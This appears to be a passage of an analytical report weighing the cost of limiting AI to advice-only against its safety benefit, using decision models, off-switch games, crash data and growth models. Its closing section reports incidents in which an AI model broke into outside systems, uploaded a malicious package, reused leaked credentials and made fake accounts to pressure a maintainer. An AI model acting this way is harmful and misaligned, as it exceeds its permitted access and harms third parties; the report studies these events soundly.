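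These figures give a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping its old standard of review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. If reviewers were working at their limit, keeping the share at 89% would have limited output to 2.4 times its earlier level, about a quarter less than the company achieved. Keeping written comments on 39% of pull requests would have limited output to about 1.7 times its earlier level, almost half less than the company achieved. The loss would have been smaller if reviewers had time to spare or the company could have trained more of them.

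That would be the loss from approving finished changes one at a time. Step approval would add the interruptions while the agent was still working, and an advice-only rule would also leave the developers to make every change themselves.

The lighter review doesn't seem to have caused an obvious fall in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but neither measure would reveal an undiscovered security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

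## How can the trade-off be calculated?

Letting an AI act instead of only advising is worthwhile if the value this adds exceeds the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. The added value is the helpfulness cost of the advice-only restriction, and researchers can estimate it with experiments like those with doctors and law students. The probability of a disaster is much harder to estimate, and it matters more the worse the disaster would be.

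### One decision

Suppose a person working alone makes the right decision 70% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time. The person follows the AI's advice in 60% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Otherwise they use their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is. Over 1,000 decisions, this works out as follows:

1. The AI gives right advice 900 times. The person follows it 540 times and gets 252 of the other 360 decisions right anyway.
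2. The AI gives wrong advice 100 times. The person follows it 30 times and gets 49 of the other 70 decisions right.

The person makes 841 right decisions out of 1,000, or 84.1%. With advice, the person gains 14.1 points of the AI's 20-point advantage, about 70%, despite following only 57% of the advice. The helpfulness cost is 59 right decisions per 1,000.

If h is the person's accuracy, a the AI's, f the share of right advice the person follows and g the share of wrong advice, the advised person's accuracy is

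a × [f + (1 − f) × h] + (1 − a) × (1 − g) × h.

A person who could always tell good advice from bad would follow the AI all 900 times it was right, reject its advice all 100 times it was wrong, and get 70 of those 100 right alone. They would be right in 970 of 1,000 cases, or 97%, compared with 90% for the AI, so restricting the AI to advice would make it more helpful. Someone who followed every recommendation would also score 90%. People can therefore match the AI by trusting it, but they have to spot its mistakes to do better.

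As with the radiologists, matching the AI gets harder as the AI improves. If people still follow 30% of its wrong advice, they have to follow 82% of its right advice when it is right 90% of the time, and more than 98% when it is right 99% of the time.

The 97% figure also depends on the person and the AI making their mistakes independently, but the same cases are often hard for both. If the person were right only 40% of the time when the AI was wrong, they would be right only 94% of the time overall, even with perfect judgement about when to follow its advice.

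### Adding harm

In this example, an AI that acts makes 0.059 more right decisions per case than an advised person. If one disaster is as bad as losing D right decisions, acting and advising are equally good when acting raises the probability of disaster by 0.059/D per decision.

| Cost of a disaster, in right decisions | Break-even added probability | Disaster-free cases needed to be 95% confident that the risk is lower |
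|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,700 | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 510,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 17 million | 51 million |

In the middle row, a million decisions would include 59,000 more right ones and about six disasters, so the benefit and harm would cancel out. The last column uses the same statistics as the proposal to check a thousand of an oracle's answers, and its figures depend on future cases resembling the tested ones. Testing can support a decision to let an AI book flights, but not a decision to let it act where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

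For very large disasters, the exact helpfulness cost hardly matters. If people ignored all the advice, letting the AI act would gain the full 20 points instead of 5.9, and the break-even probability would be only 3.4 times as high. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can easily differ by a much larger factor.

The calculation should include only the risk added by letting the AI act, because advice can also cause disasters. If people follow disastrous advice 30% of the time, the same rate as for other wrong advice in the example, an AI that only advises has 30% of the risk of one that acts. Restricting the AI to advice therefore removes 70% of the risk.

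Advice can also help the wrong person. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. They split it if both find it, and without advice each gets half on average. An AI that privately told the defender where to look would raise the defender's share to three-quarters. If the attacker heard the advice too, each would get half. The paper also proves a broader version for certain games of pure conflict, where an AI that can't tell the two sides apart and always gives defenders enough information to work out their best strategy also gives attackers enough to work out theirs.

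The size of a disaster also needs a definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) starts from the value the world would have if nobody deployed the AI. Any outcome below that is detrimental, but a small drop is hardly catastrophic. The paper measures the degree of catastrophe by how far the outcome falls from this value towards the value the world would have without the benefits of human activity. If those two values were 100 and 20, an outcome of 60 would be halfway to total catastrophe. This scale helps to compare disasters, but a comparison of advice and action needs to start from the world in which the same AI only advises.

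A company's break-even point can also differ from society's. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), firms account for their exposure to a shared loss but treat its probability as given, so they can install more AI than would be best for society.

### An adviser with different aims

The first example treated the AI's errors as honest mistakes, but an adviser may also know more than the decision-maker and want something slightly different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. Suppose the best amount for a traveller to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The travel system knows θ but earns a commission, so it would prefer the traveller to spend θ + b. The traveller's loss is the square of the difference between what they spend and θ.

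If the system decides, it spends θ + b and the traveller loses b² every time. If it may only advise, it can't pass on everything it knows. The system would inflate its exact figures if the traveller believed them, and inflate them further if the traveller corrected for this, so only rough categories are credible. When b is 0.1, the system can usefully say "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The traveller then spends the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is at 0.3 because, when θ is 0.3, the system prefers to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts, so it gains nothing by lying.

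With N categories, the average loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

where the most informative advice uses the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The first term is the loss from having only N categories, and the second arises because the bias makes them unequal in size.

| Bias b | Categories | Loss if the AI advises | Loss if the AI decides | Loss if it decides, but can't exceed 1 − b |
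|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

At a bias of 0.1, restricting the system to advice triples the loss. At 0.3, the restriction gives a slightly smaller loss, but the advice has only one category, so the traveller learns nothing from it and spends 0.5 every time. Advice stops being informative at a bias of 0.25, while letting the system decide remains better up to about 0.29. In this example, delegation is therefore better whenever advice is informative. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reaches the similar but more general conclusion that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

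The last column shows that a spending cap beats both advice and full control, even at the larger bias. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) notes a general result that decision-makers do better if they can commit in advance to a rule for using the expert's reports. Its own finding is that an unreliable channel can also help. If about one message in 126 is garbled at random, the loss from advice at a bias of 0.1 can fall from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because the lowest message might be an error, the traveller spends a little more after receiving it, which is closer to the system's preferred amount. The system can then credibly use three categories instead of two.

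These models give mixed results for a right of veto, which resembles step approval. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* gives a counterexample in which the threat of a veto deters the agent from proposing bad projects it would otherwise have carried out. If such projects are common enough, a veto is better than delegation. A count of refusals would miss this benefit, since the agent never submits the worst proposals.

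The trade-off also depends on the type of decision. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no choices and finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker has no information of their own. The agent can recommend some bad projects along with enough good ones that accepting every recommendation is still the decision-maker's best policy. A user who can't judge an AI's commands is in much the same position, and may sensibly approve them all, which effectively puts the AI in control.

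### Why the result doesn't carry over to catastrophe

In the model of the biased adviser, a traveller who delegates to an AI with a bias of 0.1 loses exactly 0.01 each time, while a traveller who knows nothing and always spends 0.5 can lose up to 0.25. The comparison favours delegation partly because the model leaves out disasters, since it assumes the AI can never cause a loss larger than 0.01.

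A small chance of a much larger loss would make delegation worse than advice. At a bias of 0.1, delegation reduces the loss by about 0.0208 per decision, so an added 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than 21 would outweigh the benefit. A loss of 21 is about 250 times the average loss of a traveller with no information. That is large for a holiday budget but small compared with an emptied bank account, let alone a catastrophe affecting millions of people.

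A small, constant bias may also be a poor description of a misaligned AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers a system that runs a restaurant and values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. The feasible outcome it rates highest sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the paper's simple models, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. This is a reason to include a term for disaster in the calculation, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely disaster is, because that depends on which flawed goals training tends to produce.

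The economic models usually assume that the decision-maker knows the size of the bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unrealistic for AI in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Their framework treats three things as uncertain: how accurate the agent is, how well its aims match the user's, and its reach (the options and problems open to it).

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the values that isn't in the box, but he is biased. When he judges whether to open the box, he is equally likely to add 4 to the value of opening it or subtract 3. If Bob decides, Alice averages 1.92, so she should keep the decision. If he had no bias, she would average 2.33. She would also average 2.33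 if Bob truthfully told her what he knew and let her choose, so in this example honest advice is better for her than deciding alone or delegating to the biased Bob.

Delegation can instead be the better choice when the delegate has greater reach. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, and Bob can open those three and two better ones. The average payoff is 0.67 if Alice chooses and 1.9 if Bob does, although both have the same beliefs and aims. Advice about the extra boxes would be useless to Alice, because only Bob can open them. She would still gain by delegating if he charged a fee of 1. But greater reach could also give Bob access to much worse boxes.

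Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, after learning its beliefs and aims, they would agree with how it ranks every pair of options. Delegating one type of task requires much less, since the agent only has to do better than the person on average across the problems likely to arise. A traveller could sensibly let a system rebook cancelled flights without trusting it to manage their pension. This is an argument against applying the same advice-only rule to all tasks, although an average is a poor guide when one of the likely problems could be ruinous.

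### When an advised person does worse than the AI alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates how good an AI has to be before removing the person improves the decision. Its main example builds on the double-counting found among radiologists. A person and an AI both estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and the loss is the squared error. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, H the precision of the person's own information and A the precision of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

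A person alone has an average loss of 1/(P + H), and the AI alone has 1/(P + A). A person who treats the AI's advice as completely new information has

1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A.

The second term is the penalty for overlap. It disappears if the AI knows nothing that the person knows. The AI alone does better than the advised person once A exceeds

[H − 2λP + √((H − 2λP)² + 8λH(P + H))] / (4λ).

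If P = 1, H = 1, and a quarter of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, this threshold is about 2.56. The person alone has a loss of 0.500, and the other losses are as follows.

| AI's precision A | AI alone | Advised person who double-counts | Advised person who combines the information perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

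The last column is always at least as good as the AI alone, because a perfectly rational person would copy the AI's answer unless their own information improved the estimate. In this model, the only reason to remove people is that they make mistakes in using advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training people, or designing advice that separates new evidence from old, would raise the threshold.

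However, their model does not account for the person's time. At a precision of 3, a perfect decision-maker reduces the loss only from 0.250 to 0.245. If that reduction took an hour of a specialist's time, a hospital might reasonably remove the specialist anyway.

More overlap makes advice less useful. When more than half of the AI's information is already familiar to the person, a weak AI makes their estimates worse. At an overlap of 60%, for instance, the AI needs a precision above 0.4 before its advice helps at all. Above 75%, an advised person is never the best choice. The person should work alone until the AI is better than they are, and the AI should work alone after that. (Both figures again assume that P and H are 1.)

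At the other extreme, a person and an AI with separate evidence can make better decisions together than either could alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both independently flag the same patient, the chance is 83%. An AI acting alone would have left that patient untreated, so it would be more helpful as an adviser.

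### Obeying and deferring

A person's mistakes matter differently when the person gives orders and the AI carries them out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from the person's orders. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra value it achieves over simply obeying. They prove that an ideal robot never does worse than an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

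For example, a traveller might value a direct flight at 10 and a connection at 6, but order the connection by mistake on 20 trips out of 100. A system that always obeyed would average 9.2, while one that corrected the mistakes would average 10, an autonomy advantage of 0.8. The more mistakes a person makes, the greater the eventual advantage, but the system also takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence.

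This depends on the system knowing what kinds of things people care about. Suppose the traveller chose five of those 20 connections deliberately, to visit a sick relative between flights. The system gains 4 on each of the 15 mistakes it corrects, or 60 in all. But if it loses 20 each time it overrides a deliberate choice, it loses 100 on the other five trips and would have done better to obey.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots that left out features the person cared about could do worse than obedient robots, while those that tracked irrelevant features eventually reached the full advantage. One remedy is for the robot to obey the first ten orders and check whether its own model would have led to the same choices. If the two often disagree, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

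*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot should wait for permission. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. Proposing the action is a simple form of step approval. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows how much they value the action, but the robot doesn't.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 8, because they block the action when it would be harmful. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. Waiting remains better than acting at once until the person is wrong a third of the time.

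If the person is perfectly rational, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting at once, at least if waiting has no downside. But if the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure its action is good should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

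Reading permission prompts takes time and may prevent little harm. In Anthropic's test of these prompts, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also approved every safe one, their checks would add only 0.027 per action for the robot that is 99% sure. Step approval can therefore be too slow for minor risks, because the user's time may be worth more than the check adds. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000 instead of −20, acting at once would lose 10.1 on average and asking these testers first would still lose about 7.4. Step approval can thus be too weak for major risks, and in this case it would be better not to take the action at all.

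A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain about what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and that the loss grows more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. Removing the uncertainty is also dangerous, because a robot that is confident but wrong has no reason to wait, even though that is when the person most needs to stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

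## Which benefits would survive, and how large could the total loss be?

An AI that only gives advice keeps nearly all of its value when a task comes up once, people can check the answer, and they lose nothing by taking their time. It loses the most value when a task needs many fast decisions or continuous control. The total loss to society depends on how much work is of each kind, and on whether something else would have slowed down an AI that was free to act. No published estimate isolates the effect of the advice-only restriction, so worked examples are the best available guide to the size of the loss.

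### A proof that people can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c works.

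The useful product was text, accompanied by a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians did not have to trust the AI or retrace its search. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Under an advice-only rule, a person would have had to start the checker and publish the result, which is very little work. The rule could have added more work during the search, if the AI ran the checker many times while looking for the proof.

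An AI could not have gained much by using the algorithm either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The gain is knowledge, since many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

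People still have to understand a proof to build on it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow responds to complaints about the writing in 712 papers that OpenAI released that month. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. The time people spend understanding a proof isn't part of the helpfulness cost, because an AI that can act can't understand it for them. Fortnow suggests asking an AI for help with the hard steps, which an AI limited to advice could still give.

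Few tasks are this favourable. The table compares the proof with other examples. Its last column gives rough judgements, except where experiments have measured the loss.

| Task | Actions a person must take | How long each can wait | Can the person check the advice? | Likely loss under an advice-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a proof | One or two | Weeks | Yes, with a computer | Almost none |
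| Choosing a drug to test | A few | Weeks | Only through trials | Small |
| Diagnosing a patient | A few per patient | Minutes to days | Partly | From none to all of the AI's advantage |
| Writing software | Hundreds per job | Hours | Partly, with tests | Large, mostly in people's time |
| Replacing a cancelled flight at night | One | Minutes | Yes | Everything, if the traveller is asleep |
| Braking before a collision | One | About a second | No | More than half, in most studies of cars |

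The cancelled flight shows that a task has to meet all three conditions. It needs only one decision, and the traveller could easily check the recommendation, but it is urgent.

### Warning the driver or braking the car

The closest thing to a direct comparison of advice and action comes from road safety. A forward collision warning alerts the driver to an obstacle, while automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars with only the warning, cars with both systems, and the same models with neither. Cicchino did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit.

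Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front 17% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking. Cars with both did so 43% less often. Out of 1,000 such crashes, the warning alone would prevent 170 and the combination 430. Limiting the system to a warning would therefore lose 260 of the 430 prevented crashes, or 60% of the benefit.

Time probably explains much of this. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 40 metres in a second and a half, so a driver who takes that long to react may hit the obstacle before touching the brake.

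Other studies of cars also found that automatic braking helped more than warnings alone. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 states and covered several makes. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues) used data from US carmakers and the government on 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes. For large trucks, however, *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (IIHS, 2020) found that braking did not help more than warnings.

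| Study and type of rear-end crash | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with warning and braking | Share of the benefit from warning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, General Motors cars, all | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| Cicchino, General Motors cars, with injuries | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| Cicchino, several makes, all | 27% | 50% | 54% |
| Cicchino, several makes, with injuries | 20% | 56% | 36% |
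| Aukema and colleagues, all | 16% | 49% | 33% |
| Aukema and colleagues, with injuries | 19% | 53% | 36% |
| IIHS, large trucks | 44% | 41% | 107% |

Automatic braking has since improved. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, reports that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models. PARTS couldn't update the comparison with warnings because too few newer models had a warning alone. The US road safety agency NHTSA's web page *PARTS* gives a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries, approaching 60% in newer models.

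In the 2017 study, cars that could brake for themselves were also struck from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they stopped more sharply, while cars with only a warning were struck 13% less often. Suppose cars without either system would strike another vehicle 100 times and be struck 100 times. With the warning, those 200 crashes fall to 160, and with braking they fall to 170. If we count both kinds of crash equally, the warning did slightly better.

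Later evidence makes this less worrying. Researchers often estimate the effect of braking by comparing how often cars strike others with how often others strike them. If braking halved the first number and raised the second by 20%, this method would show a reduction of 58% instead of 50%. But NHTSA reports that the method gave 48%, while a separate calculation using each vehicle's mileage gave 50%. The two estimates would probably differ more if a 20% rise were typical.

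Buyers also chose these systems, and careful drivers may have been more likely to pay for them. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) reports that most of the cars in the study of several makes had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Some of the apparent benefit may have come from this feature. The warning and braking systems may also have used different sensors, in which case the comparison is not purely between advice and action.

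The truck result surprised the researchers. IIHS suggests that differences in the drivers or in the systems each company bought might explain it. If professional drivers react faster, advice could be nearly as useful as action even with only seconds to spare, but the study didn't test this.

Permission to act doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. Aukema and colleagues found no significant effect from systems that only warn drivers when they drift out of their lane. Adding automatic steering reduced the number of cars running off the road by 8%, a much smaller reduction than automatic braking achieved in rear-end crashes.

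Emergency braking is also a much simpler job than most of the work people might give an AI. It has one obvious action, a clear measure of success and almost no time for discussion. The 60% loss is a reasonable guide to other tasks with those features, such as shutting down a failing machine, but a poor guide to work like a business plan, which people can consider for a week.

### When the patient's body sets the pace

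Permission to act adds little in a clinical trial, because the AI would still have to wait for the patients' results. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and the first patient in its Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Suppose ten decisions during the trial each take a week longer because a person has to make them. If none of that waiting overlaps with other work, approval comes ten weeks late, which adds roughly 5% to a wait of about 180 weeks. The restriction could matter more in the earlier search for a drug. If chemists make and test compounds in 50 rounds, and wait two days for a person's decision in each round, the search takes 100 days longer.

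### Adding up a whole economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the essential tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. Machines make the automated goods plentiful and cheap, so people spend a growing share of their money on everything else.

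Later work calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that weak links could keep growth from accelerating quickly even if machines take over most tasks. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that any cognitive tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

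These models are about what machines can do. An advice-only restriction would keep people doing tasks that machines could do, so it would deliberately create weak links. A small example shows how much this might reduce output.

Suppose planning accounts for 30% of an economy's output, actions on a computer for another 30%, and physical or personal work for 40%. AI can multiply the amount of planning and computer work by 100, but it can't do the physical or personal work. Under an advice-only restriction, it multiplies only the planning, and people still do everything else at their old pace. Total output, compared with its original level, is

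[Σ sᵢ × xᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where sᵢ is each kind of work's share, xᵢ is the factor by which the amount of it grows, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between kinds of work. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes the product of each xᵢ raised to the power sᵢ.)

| Elasticity σ | Output with advice only | Output if the AI can act | Share of output lost to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
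| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 42% |
| 1 | 3.98 | 15.8 | 75% |
| 2 | 13.7 | 41.0 | 67% |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the value that fitted the data on software releases, the restriction reduces output by 17%. The loss is fairly small because the physical work limits even an AI that can act. At an elasticity of 1, extra computer work can make up for much of the shortage of physical work, so the restriction reduces output by three-quarters. The share lost is slightly lower at 2, because the extra planning can then replace some of the computer work that the AI isn't allowed to do.

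The example keeps people in their old jobs. If those who used to plan could move to the remaining work and do it equally well, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 2.03 with advice only. If the AI could act, people would leave computer work too, and output would reach 6.02. The loss would be 66% instead of 42%. Moving people to the slow tasks raises output in both cases, but it raises output more when the AI has freed more people.

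If robots could also do the physical and personal work, an AI that was free to act could multiply all work by 100, and output would rise 100-fold. With advice only, output would still be 1.42 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, so under the restriction society would lose about 99% of what it could produce.

Weak links therefore give good reason to expect a modest loss only while something besides the restriction is holding work back. The loss could grow from small to very large as AI and robots improve. The total loss depends more on how soon that happens than on the exact elasticity.

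All the shares in this example are invented. The example also assumes that people follow every piece of good advice, which makes the loss look smaller, and that the AI never makes mistakes when it acts, which makes the loss look larger. It measures output rather than welfare. A tenth car adds less to a family's life than the first, so losing half of a very large output may do much less than half the harm of losing all of it.

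Longer lives may count differently from extra consumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites work by Charles Jones on how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The tolerable risk is much higher if the AI also lowers death rates.

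### How much a delay matters

Some benefits would only be delayed. People who follow an AI's advice might find the same cures as an AI that could act, but ten years later. Bostrom's work shows that how much such a delay matters depends mainly on whose lives count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, including that of everyone who might ever live. On this view, each year of delay wastes a vast number of possible lives, because stars burn without anyone using their energy. But the usable future lasts for billions of years, so a delay would take away only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction would take away nearly all of it. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more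 than 10 million years.

The 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

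(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%.

This compares launching superintelligence with never having it. An advice-only AI would come somewhere in between, because people could still use its ideas. Suppose that it carries no risk of extinction but delivers the same medical advances d years later than an AI that can act. If people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year in the meantime, letting the AI act raises life expectancy as long as the added risk of killing everyone is below

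(1 − e^(−d/40)) × (1 − 40/1,400).

The table gives this limit for several delays. In the third column, each future year of life counts 3% less than the year before. The last column uses the estimate from *Astronomical Waste*.

| Delay caused by the restriction | Limit if only existing people count | With a 3% discount rate | Limit if all possible people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4% | 2.4% | Less than 1 in a billion |
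| 10 years | 21% | 19% | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 40 years | 61% | 39% | Less than 1 in 25 million |
| The benefits never arrive | 97% | 44% | Could be close to 100% |

Someone who counts only existing people should accept at least 24 million times as much risk to avoid a one-year delay as someone who counts everyone who might ever live. Experiments on how well people use AI advice could not settle a disagreement that large.

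Discounting makes almost no difference to the loss from a short delay. It reduces the value of the extra centuries, but it also makes people less willing to wait for them, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Discounting matters much more if the benefits never arrive, because then the centuries themselves are lost.

The figures for existing people also depend on a cure for ageing. Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond human ability might not provide one. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall from 97% to 33% when the alternative is never having superintelligence, and from 21% to 7% when the alternative is a ten-year delay.

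Advice could also reduce what people lose by waiting. If it raised life expectancy from 40 to 60 years during the ten-year delay, the limit would fall from 21% to 15%. Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During that pause, the AI could be restricted to giving advice, so that people got some of the benefits while researchers worked on safety.

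In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. If research progresses very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little. Similarly, a temporary advice-only restriction would be worth extending only while the extra time makes it safer to let the AI act.

Bostrom does not present the 2026 calculation as a complete moral case. In an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the analysis that counts future generations because the paper was already long. Replying to a critic of the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper favours abhorrent under present circumstances.

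Even people who care only about those now alive have reason to question the 97%. It depends on accepting a near-certainty of dying now in return for a small chance of living for 1,400 years. If a person values the square root of their years of life, so that each extra year matters less than the last, the limit falls to 83%. The calculation also leaves out many people's wish for their children and their culture to outlive them.

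A permanent restriction would be hard to justify on either view if it kept most of the benefits out of reach. It would deny existing people the longer lives, and could deprive future generations of far more than any delay would. On the view in *Astronomical Waste*, permanently reducing the value of the whole future by 10% would be as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. But if people following advice would eventually achieve everything an AI could by acting, even a permanent rule would cause only a delay. On the view that counts all possible people, a thousand-year delay would then be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million.

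## How much safety does the restriction buy?

Any delay the advice-only restriction causes is worth accepting only if the restriction removes enough risk. It prevents harm that an AI would need its own access to computers, money or machines to do. It doesn't prevent harm that people do by following the AI's advice, so its safety benefit depends heavily on how often people follow harmful advice.

AI systems have already done harm of the kind the restriction would prevent. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. One of the 15 systems that installed the package leaked login details, which Claude then used to enter a security company's database.

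The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests that July. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

A model that could only send text to its user could not have done any of this by itself. But a narrower precaution might have been enough, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended. The restriction therefore deserves full credit only for preventing harm that such precautions would miss.

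The attack on the software project also needed a person's approval. An AI adviser can't open fake accounts, but it could recommend the same code to a maintainer who had asked it for help and was used to trusting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A user who asked only for the next step might therefore have been told to attack, without the useful warning that a direct question about harm would have produced.

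### How persuasive can an adviser be?

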